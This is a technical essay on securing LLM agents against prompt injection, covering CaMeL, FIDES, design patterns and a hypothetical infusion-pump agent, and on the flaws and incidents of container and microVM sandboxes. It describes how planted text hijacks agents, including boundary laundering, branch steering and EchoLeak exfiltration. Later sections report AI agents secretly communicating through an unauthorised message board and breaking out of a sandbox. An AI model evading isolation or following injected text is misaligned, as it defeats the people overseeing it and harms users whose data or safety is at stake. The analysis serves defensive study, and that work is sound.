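An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that chooses the actions. The controller may show an answer to the privileged model only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for instance because the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

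This guarantee holds only if the controller is correct and the user doesn't paste outside text into the request. Willison published no measurements. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use. He also worried that a mistake in a later feature would let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

The design also had a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind found two years later. Willison (2025) describes it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. Text planted in the notes could make it return an attacker's address, and the assistant would then follow the plan and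 send the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL: a program with labelled values

Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind closed this gap with CaMeL (2025). Before the system reads anything untrusted, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy, which is a short function, checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

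In the example with Bob, the address comes from the notes, so it inherits their untrusted label. A policy for the email tool could require the user's approval before sending to an untrusted recipient. The quarantined model can still return the wrong address, but the document won't go there unless the user approves the address.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the guarantee in two parts. The first, called control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The second is that every call satisfies the policies. Untrusted data can determine which of the planned branches the program takes but can't add a new one, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that the data are true.

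The designers have to trust the interpreter, the labels and the policies. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL also treats the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. The privileged model must also plan competently, because a careless plan can do harm even without an attacker.

The evidence on how many tasks CaMeL can complete is mixed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL's released code on the AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system. The adapter used to connect CaMeL to the benchmark may have lowered its score. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents.

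Peters-Gill and colleagues offer a better comparison because they ran the same five models with and without CaMeL. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. To make CaMeL work reasonably well, the researchers had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process those outputs without access to them.

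These tests used no policies, so the losses came only from planning in advance. Most failures occurred because CaMeL could not tell that a task needed another step until a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add the step then, but CaMeL can only follow a branch it has already written. Strict policies would presumably block some further tasks.

CaMeL's design explains why none of the 629 attacks succeeded, and an attacker who knows the design still has to find a flaw in the interpreter, the labels or the policies. The same result would be weak evidence if it depended on the model's judgement, as the rates for trained defences showed.

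### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, has a planner that chooses one action at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of writing the whole program in advance. The software keeps a label for the planner's context window. When a tool returns data, the software shows the planner any part that would leave this label unchanged. It stores the rest in variables and shows the planner only their names. The planner might see an email's date, for example, but not its subject or text.

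The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but the planner's context window then takes on the variable's label, and the policies may forbid many of the planner's later actions.

A policy can make an exception for short answers. The software can force the quarantined model to reply in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and record that form in the label. The policy may then let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no, because a single bit can hardly contain an instruction. For example, the planner could learn whether an email requests a meeting without reading the email.

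Costa and colleagues use two main policies. A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if the planner produced it from trusted information. Data may leave only through a channel where every reader has permission to see that data. Policies can also set different rules for each argument of a tool call, so that a message must have a trusted recipient but may contain untrusted text.

For secrecy, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of actions, changing the secret data does not change the public data those actions produce. The secrets may still affect which sequence the agent chooses. Noninterference would rule out that influence, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. FIDES assumes that the user's messages, system messages,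 tool descriptions and choice of model are trustworthy.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Setting | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent under the policies | FIDES under the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
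| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner. That is the difference between the last two columns, where both agents face the same policies. FIDES scored about 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent. It did considerably better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, which put it 16 points ahead of the ordinary agent under the policies and raised its score in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

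There were 152 successful attacks on the undefended agent, 21 on FIDES with its policies switched off, and none on FIDES with them on. Hiding text in variables therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the policies were needed to stop the rest because the planner sometimes opened a variable that contained planted text.

Two details make this zero less impressive. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real developer has to label fields without knowing where attacks will appear. They also did not count attacks that changed only the wording of a message, though in a hospital, a changed word in a message to a nurse could matter a great deal.

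### Design patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and ensuring that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to achieve this.

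| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted form | Falsify the answer about its own document |
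| Dual LLM | Only a model without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that this model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program passes to tools |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the window once the agent has used it | Influence the steps before its removal |

One of the paper's ten case studies is a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, asks a doctor, and relays the answer. A patient could write an instruction that makes the chatbot misrepresent the doctor. If the software deletes the patient's words before the model reads the doctor's reply, only the model's own summary of the symptoms can still carry the instruction. Replacing that summary with a form that has no free-text fields removes this route. According to the paper, the form should preserve most of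 the chatbot's usefulness, as long as symptoms fit into fixed fields.

These case studies are arguments about designs, not experiments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that most applications will need a combination of patterns.

### The infusion pump with labels

Suppose an outside clinic sends the hospital a letter about a patient, and the pump's agent has to take it into account. The maker can use a design like CaMeL and state which sources each value may come from.

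| Value | Sources that the policy accepts | What the letter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Scan of the patient's wristband | Nothing |
| Drug | Signed prescription in the hospital's system | Nothing |
| Command to start, stop or change the infusion | Request from the nurse | Nothing |
| Comment on the nurse's screen | Any source | Fill it with any text |
| Proposed rate | Any source, but only as a number that passes the limit checker and that the nurse confirms | Move it anywhere from 0 to 5 milligrams an hour |

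When the nurse asks for a new rate, the privileged model writes a program without seeing the letter. The program fetches the prescription and the notes, has a quarantined model suggest a rate and write a comment, and shows both to the nurse. If the letter contains an instruction to switch to another drug, the quarantined model may follow it and return that drug's name, but the program has no step that uses the name. Even if a badly written program passed the name to the pump, the policy would block it because it is labeled untrusted.

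The maker could also check the program before it runs. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through them. Under one of their example rules, if a quarantined model picks a computer to disconnect from the network, the agent can't disconnect it until something has confirmed the choice. A similar rule for the pump would forbid any rate from a quarantined model from reaching the motor before the nurse confirms it. If a program breaks the rule, the checker returns the path where this happens, and the privileged model can try to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

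The rate is the hardest value to handle. A policy that accepted only trusted rates would reject every proposal based on the letter, making the agent useless for this patient. FIDES's exception for short answers seems to solve this. If the pump accepts rates from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1, there are 51 possible answers, or less than 6 bits, which is too little for an attacker to fit in a useful instruction.

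But the attacker doesn't need an instruction if one of the 51 answers is itself harmful. For the patient with failing kidneys, 4 is an overdose. Even one bit could be dangerous if it determined whether to stop the infusion. Limiting the size of an answer prevents it from hijacking the agent's later decisions but doesn't make the answer safe to act on, so the pump still needs the limit checker.

### When everything becomes untrusted

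Untrusted labels tend to spread. Suppose one note in 20 contains text from outside the hospital, and the agent summarises 20 notes chosen at random. The chance that none contains outside text is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Nearly two-thirds of such summaries would therefore be labelled untrusted, and so would anything the agent derived from them.

When Costa and colleagues enforced the policies on an ordinary agent in the FIDES tests, its completion rate on the bank tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, because one untrusted value in its context window was enough to block most later actions. FIDES recovered only part of this loss. Many of the bank tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

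Researchers have tried to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for the messages that influenced the model's answer and generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label, although untrusted text may still have influenced which messages the software kept. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists two newer systems. NeuroTaint follows untrusted data through both the model and the ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

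Precision can weaken the guarantee, however, because if a language model estimates which text mattered, an attacker may be able to fool that model too. Keeping data in named variables avoids this problem, but it slows agents down substantially, according to another survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). A pump that changes its rate a few times a day can tolerate a delay of several seconds, so its maker has little reason to prefer the model's estimate.

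The results with o1 and the two strongest models under CaMeL suggest that the loss of useful work is also smaller for better models. But a better model still can't complete a task that the policy forbids. If the only evidence of a patient's kidney failure is in the outside letter, someone has to decide whether to believe it.

### Human approval

Designers usually leave that decision to a person. CaMeL can prompt the user for approval before sending anything to an unknown address, and the pump can prompt the nurse to confirm each rate.

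Willison expected human approval to fail for assistants in general, because people who constantly have to approve things learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. If one proposed rate in 200 is wrong, a nurse should approve 199 for every one she refuses, so she gets little practice at refusing.

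Defenders reply that labels let the system ask less often and more precisely. It can automatically approve a rate based only on hospital records, and ask about the few that depend on outside text. The nurse could then see that the kidney-function value came from an outside letter and compare it with the laboratory's result. Costa and colleagues also suggest planners that take the policies into account and search for a way to finish the task without breaking them.

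One system described in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* uses machine learning to predict which requests the user would approve, so it can ask less often. That may be reasonable for calendar entries, but in a pump it would let a learned component decide when the safeguard applies, and the maker would have to justify that component too.

### Wrong labels and policies

CaMeL enforces whatever policies it is given. If the pump's maker mistakenly labels the outside clinic's letters as trusted, CaMeL will let the contents of those letters determine the drug. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, was uneasy about any design that expects ordinary users to do this.

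Some labels are guesses. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but they caution against weakening the guarantee this way. Adaptive attacks usually defeat such detectors, so the upgraded label would provide little assurance.

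*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that information-flow control is easy to get wrong, especially at the boundary between the code that tracks labels and everything around it. It identifies a gap in CaMeL that closely resembles Denning's example. When a program skips an assignment because of an untrusted condition, the variable can keep its trusted label, even though its value now depends on that condition. The paper also notes that many systems deliberately relax their rules to stay usable, and that reviewers find these exceptions hard to check.

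Peters-Gill and colleagues, who built on CaMeL's interpreter, accept that their system has the same gap, but they attribute it to the implementation rather than the design and plan to repair it. This is a fair answer, because developers can fix and test an interpreter and perhaps eventually prove it correct, which nobody can do for a model's judgement. Until they close the gap, though, the released program does not fully provide the design's guarantee.

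A pump maker has an easier job than the developer of a general assistant because the pump has few tools, the maker can write the policies instead of leaving them to nurses, and a reviewer can read the whole list in an afternoon.

### Leaks through the choice of action

Suppose the agent requests a visit from an addiction specialist only when the notes mention drug dependence. The request contains no text from the notes, but anyone who can see the ward's visit list learns something about the patient. FIDES permits this because explicit secrecy covers the data an action carries, but not the decision to take the action.

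One visible yes-or-no decision reveals at most one bit, but ten can reveal ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 possibilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL retried after a policy blocked a program, so a series of failures could gradually reveal information. The version by Peters-Gill and colleagues does not retry.

Costa and colleagues defend the weaker guarantee as a practical compromise and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for phones, also use it. This guarantee blocks the attacks that can steal a whole document at once. If a particular fact is sensitive enough, the maker can keep the agent's actions from depending on it, for instance by having the agent request the same set of visits for every patient on the ward.

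### Agents that call other agents

A system made of several secure agents may not be secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. One coordinated the task, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user wanted to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but text planted in the database caused the system to also email the applicants' data to an outside address.

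None of the agents had broken its own rules. The coordinator inserted the untrusted summary into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The data lost their label between the agents, a failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may request, any hierarchy of two or more such agents allows this failure if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

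Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data with their labels intact, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data.

A test of multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo used 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

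GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of this protection, so a developer might reasonably ask why they should give up 13 points of useful work to add it. Peters-Gill and colleagues answer that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. For an office assistant, the developer may still prefer the extra work done. For a pump, a perfect score is not enough, because the developer can't tell from it why the next attack will fail.

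A hospital could easily create the same problem by having the pump's agent send its summary of the notes to a pharmacy agent as an ordinary message. An instruction in the outside letter could then reach the pharmacy agent as if it were a request from the ward.

### False data without instructions

Labels record where data came from, but not whether the data are true. If the outside letter wrongly states that the patient's kidneys are healthy, that statement is not an instruction, so a detector doesn't flag it and the interpreter doesn't block it. The program runs as planned, the quarantined model reads the letter correctly, and the pump proposes 4 milligrams an hour.

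False data can also determine which branch of the plan an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it must plan for many situations in advance. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

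The researchers then showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to an attacker's website. The plan already had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the attack added no new action. They call this kind of attack branch steering. As defenses, they tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first model's reading of the screen. Both checks make the attack harder, but the researchers designed attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each.

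Defenders of these designs reply that they never claimed the designs would detect lies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a well-designed agent leaves the attacker with no more power than an ordinary liar. In one of their examples, an agent looks for invoices among a set of files. Planted text can make it mistake a file for an invoice, but the attacker could achieve the same by adding a real invoice to the files. The planted text can't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

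This reply is strong for invoices, where a false entry can do only limited damage, but with the pump an ordinary false statement about kidney function can be fatal. The maker can reduce the danger by accepting kidney results only from the hospital's laboratory and using the outside letter only for the comment on the nurse's screen. The agent then loses some correct information from other clinics, and the nurse may have to order a new blood test.

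Even a trusted source can supply the wrong data. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find the records that Peters-Gill and colleagues' system had requested, and returned records for a different machine or period instead. The coordinating agent, which had written its program in advance, sometimes continued with the wrong records. A pump could similarly use another patient's kidney results, even if they were correctly labelled as trusted. Ordinary code can catch this error by comparing the patient number and date on the result with those in the request, and stopping the program if they differ.

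## Sandboxes and shared tools: flaws and incidents on record

Labels and policies protect the pump only if the agent can't get around the software that enforces them. Many agents can write and run programs, and an unrestricted program could rewrite the policies or send its own commands to the motor. Developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, write or contact. Few sandboxes come with proofs like those for seL4. Most rely on testing and a long history of finding and fixing flaws.

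### Five ways to confine a program

To open a file or send a message, a program has to ask the operating system's kernel through a system call. Linux has more than 300 system calls. Each runs kernel code, which has full control of the machine, so a bug in that code can let a sandboxed program escape. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of this code the program can still reach.

A container is a group of ordinary programs that Linux gives a private view of the machine. One kernel feature controls which files, programs and network connections they can see, and another caps their memory and processor time. But all the containers on a machine use the same kernel. They also share its in-memory copies of files, as E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail* points out, so corruption in those copies can spread from one container to the rest. E2B sells a competing kind of sandbox, but its description of containers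 is accurate.

A system-call filter is a list of the calls that a program may make, and the kernel refuses all others. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks a few dozen calls by default, but a program that only does arithmetic could run with just a handful allowed. Linux's standard filter can check the numbers passed with a call but not the text they refer to, so it can block all file opening but can't allow one file by name.

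Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between a confined program and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, so the confined program never calls the host's kernel directly. gVisor still makes some system calls to the host, but a filter limits it to a much smaller set. To take over the machine, an attacker would normally have to compromise gVisor and then exploit a flaw in the host's kernel that is reachable through those calls. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls.

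Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs each workload in a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own Linux kernel. The processor's virtualisation hardware keeps each microVM's memory separate. Firecracker supplies only a few simple virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card. It had about 50,000 lines of code when it was published, while QEMU, a common general-purpose alternative, had more than a million. Vercel, a cloud company that rents out such sandboxes, calls the microVM the standard way to run code for agents.

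Software fault isolation confines a program by changing the program itself. In the simplest version, a compiler adds an instruction before each memory access that forces the address into a permitted range. If the range has 16 addresses and starts at 32, the instruction replaces any address a with

32 + (a mod 16).

Address 35 stays 35, but address 70 becomes 38. A faulty program can corrupt its own data this way, but not another program's. WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, uses a related method. A program's addresses are positions within its own block of memory, and the software that runs it stops any access outside the block. The program also can't make system calls and can only call the functions that its host provides.

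| Sandbox | What neighbours share | What has to work correctly | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel, its copies of files, hardware | The container software and the host kernel | Testing, wide use, repaired flaws |
| Container with a strict filter | The same, through fewer calls | The filter and the kernel code behind the permitted calls | The same |
| gVisor | Host kernel, reached through gVisor | gVisor, and the host kernel as a second barrier | Testing and repaired flaws in both layers |
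| Firecracker | Hardware, hypervisor, the host's network and storage code | Firecracker, the KVM hypervisor and much of the host kernel | Testing, repaired flaws, proofs about parts of Firecracker |
| WebAssembly | One program's address space | The compiler or runtime, and every function the host provides | Testing, repaired flaws, proofs for some research compilers |

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest, though WebAssembly is hard to place. Its boundary is simple enough that researchers have built a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it enforces the boundary. But the confined code shares an address space with its host, so one compiler error can breach the sandbox completely. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, had such an error in 2023, and its developers rated the severity 9.9 out of 10. As a precaution, browsers run WebAssembly inside a filtered process.

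Running a language model on a graphics processor (GPU) complicates the choice of sandbox because the model needs the GPU's driver, a large program that usually runs in the host's kernel. gVisor can pass requests through to NVIDIA's driver, but the driver then becomes part of the trusted computing base. WebAssembly is better suited to small programs that an agent writes than to the model itself.

### The record of repaired flaws

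Software projects publish an advisory when they fix a security flaw, usually with a severity score from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as high, and 9 or more as critical. The score depends on how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be. It isn't a probability, so a pump maker can't turn it into a failure rate for IEC 61508.

Docker and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, commonly start each container with a small program called runc. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three flaws in runc, each of which could let a program escape its container entirely. Sarai had told vendors 20 days earlier so that they could prepare. *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (CNCF, 2025), an overview from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, scores each flaw at 7.3.

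OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, describes one of the three flaws as mainly a more sophisticated version of a problem from 2019. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces it to an incomplete fix for a different 2019 flaw. Either way, for about six years users had been running software in which an old problem seemed to be fixed.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the company's GPUs, also had a series of flaws, over a much shorter period. NVIDIA fixed a critical flaw in September 2024, a bypass of that fix in February 2025, and another critical flaw in July 2025. Developers who run a language model in a container with an NVIDIA GPU often depend on this toolkit, so its flaws can affect them even if the container software itself is sound.

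Advisories also cover less dramatic problems. The containerd project (2026) reported that a malicious container image could exhaust memory and crash containerd, a program that manages running containers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46680* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how containers meant to run without administrator rights could obtain them. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) covers a runc flaw that could delete or create certain files on the host. Docker's normal setup blocks it, but Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* notes that some other tools built on runc are exposed.

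| Software | Published | Severity | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | January 2024 | 8.6, high | Escape from the container | 1.1.12 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | September 2024 | 9.0, critical | Access to the host | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | February 2025 | 8.3, high | Access to the host despite the earlier fix | 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | July 2025 | 9.0, critical | Running code with raised privileges | 1.17.8 |
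| runc, three flaws | November 2025 | 7.3 each, high | Escape from the container | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 |
| containerd | June 2026 | Moderate | Crash of the container manager | 2.3.2 and four older branches |
| containerd | July 2026 | High | Unintended administrator rights inside the container | 2.3.1 and three older branches |
| runc | July 2026 | 3.3, low | Changes to certain host files | 1.3.6, 1.4.3, 1.5.0 |

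These scores reflect security priorities, which don't always match the safety priorities for a medical device. If a pump relied on containerd to restart a crashed limit checker, the moderate flaw could leave the pump without a checker until someone intervened. A critical flaw that only leaked patient data would be serious, but it wouldn't change the dose.

MicroVMs have fewer escapes on record, but they also depend on code outside their own, such as the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a Linux flaw with a severity of 9.3 that affected Vercel's Firecracker sandboxes. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it in October 2026, during a contest Vercel had set up to test the sandboxes. Code inside a virtual machine could read the host's memory indefinitely, about 32 bytes at a time. On his own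 machines, configured to match Vercel's, Yibelo could also take control of the host or crash it, along with every sandbox on it. Nobody has reported a real attack, and Vercel said that no contest entry showed anyone reading a customer's files.

The flaw was in the host's Linux networking code, not in Firecracker. The host kernel processes whatever the virtual machine sends, so isolation depends on more code than Firecracker's own 50,000 lines. The fix added a check at five places in the kernel. Its author described it as "a defence in depth measure", and it is deliberately partial, so operators can't assume that installing it fully solves the problem.

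Vercel argues that an agent doesn't have to break out of its virtual machine if the designers have overlooked a single network path. That same month, researchers at the security startup AIR found such a path in Vercel's own product. According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, the filter meant to restrict agents to approved destinations could let data through to others. The virtual machine's memory protection was irrelevant to this flaw. For the pump, having no network is probably better than filtering one, because the proposer needs only one line to the patient records and one to the checker.

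### When the isolated program can look for flaws

Yibelo's main tool was the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. He told The Hacker News that it did most of the reasoning, while people directed the work and checked the findings. Models can now do much of a human tester's work, and a sandbox may contain such a model.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The evaluator METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

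Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. SecurityWeek, a news site, reports that the model broke out of a browser sandbox in OpenAI's tests.

Some evidence points the other way, because the strongest targets in one set of tests withstood GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports success rates on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also none of the elite ones, so the rates at the three lower levels at least doubled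 in one generation.

All this weakens a common argument in safety cases, that a sandbox is adequate because nobody knows of a flaw in it. Suppose there is an even chance that a sandbox has an exploitable flaw, and that the testers would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one remains is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6.

With an ordinary program in the sandbox, someone or something has to trigger the flaw by accident. If that happens once in 10,000 devices with the flaw, the overall risk is 1 in 60,000. If the program can search for flaws and would find half of those the testers missed, the risk is 1 in 12, even though the sandbox and the test results are the same. The numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them.

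Even without AI, a clean record can end quickly. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that participants at a contest in Berlin in May 2026 demonstrated 39 previously unknown flaws in two days. Until then, the affected vendors could presumably have said they knew of no such flaws. The organisers paid $908,750 for the flaws, or about $23,000 each.

Makers can use the same models defensively, by having a capable one attack the sandbox before release and then fixing the flaws it finds. AISI has published a benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Such testing is worthwhile, but a sandbox's success against the best model of 2025 is little evidence that it would contain a model from late 2026. A maker who upgrades the model inside would need to repeat the tests with an attacking model at least as capable as the new one.

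The isolated model's abilities also make a large difference. A small model that returns one number and can't run code has no practical way to search for flaws in the kernel beneath it, while an agent with a command line can try thousands of things an hour. Taking away the command line may therefore protect the pump more than moving from containers to microVMs. This matters less on seL4, because its integrity theorem means a program searching for flaws can violate integrity only where the proof's assumptions are false.

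A sandbox that limits a program's actions may still contain plenty of information about its surroundings, which the program can learn without escaping. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

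### The confused deputy

A sandbox can work perfectly while the model inside it misuses a tool it has permission to use. Norm Hardy described the general problem in a 1988 essay, *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

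The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Stronger isolation of the compiler wouldn't have helped, because it needed the permission for its real job. Hardy's remedy required the user to supply the permission along with the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would then have had no permission to supply. seL4 manages permissions this way, as tokens that one program can pass to another.

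Hardy's compiler mixed up two sources of authority at one place in its code, where a programmer could fix the problem. David C doubts that anyone can fix a language model this way.

The main example on record is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security revealed that an outsider could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could draw on that email, and its text could lead Copilot to disclose internal information to the sender. The employee did not need to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3, repaired it on its own servers, and said it knew of no affected customers.

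EchoLeak did not require Copilot to leave a sandbox. Copilot was supposed to read the employee's email, read the company's files, and produce answers that the employee's software would display. A Firecracker virtual machine around the model would have allowed all three. The harm came from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An assistant is much less useful without the first two, so designers usually try to close or control the third. Label-based checks on tool calls are a systematic way to do that.

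The dangerous combination is different for the pump, because an attacker can hurt the patient without sending any data out. Suppose the hospital gave the proposer in the common-tools pump its file tool so that it could save a log. If text in a note leads the model to change the limit in the drug library from 5 to 50, the file tool's permissions allow the change. The checker then works correctly but compares the proposed rate with the wrong limit. The sandbox's logs would probably show a normal write by an authorised program.

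The remedy is to remove the overlap between what the proposer can write and what the checker relies on. The log can be stored separately, with a tool that only adds entries. A pharmacist's program with its own credentials can maintain the drug library, and the checker can reject any library without a valid signature. None of these measures depends on how the model interprets the note.

### A leak with no attacker

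Shared services can also accidentally send one user's data to another. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. A few days later, OpenAI said the cause was a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch data from a cache. Requests from many users shared the same connections to the cache. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its response could stay on the connection and go to the next user.

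That morning, OpenAI changed a server in a way that caused many more cancellations, which exposed the bug. OpenAI estimated that the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period may have been visible to others. These details included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of cards, but not full card numbers.

The fault was in a shared infrastructure component that most diagrams of the system would probably have left out. The language model did not contribute to the incident, and each conversation had its own context window.

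OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that cached data belonged to the user who requested it. Comparing patient numbers before the pump uses a kidney result is the same kind of check. Such checks take little work and catch mix-ups from any cause, including ones the designers haven't thought of.

### What incident records can establish

One confirmed incident is enough to show that a failure is possible and which assumption was wrong. PwnEscape shows that a microVM's safety depends on the host's networking code. EchoLeak shows that a model can leak data using only the access it should have. A pump maker can check whether the route in each case also exists in its pump.

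The records are much less informative about how often things go wrong, because they rarely include how many systems ran safely and for how long. They also omit incidents that nobody noticed or published. If people notice one incident in five and publish half of those, only one in ten becomes public. Ten incidents would then produce no public report about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Tool misuse may be especially easy to miss, since the log shows a permitted program performing a permitted action.

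Published investigations have limits too. According to Greenblatt, the METR investigation covered 7 to 13 July 2026, although OpenAI said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the security breach, which a maker choosing a sandbox would most want to know.

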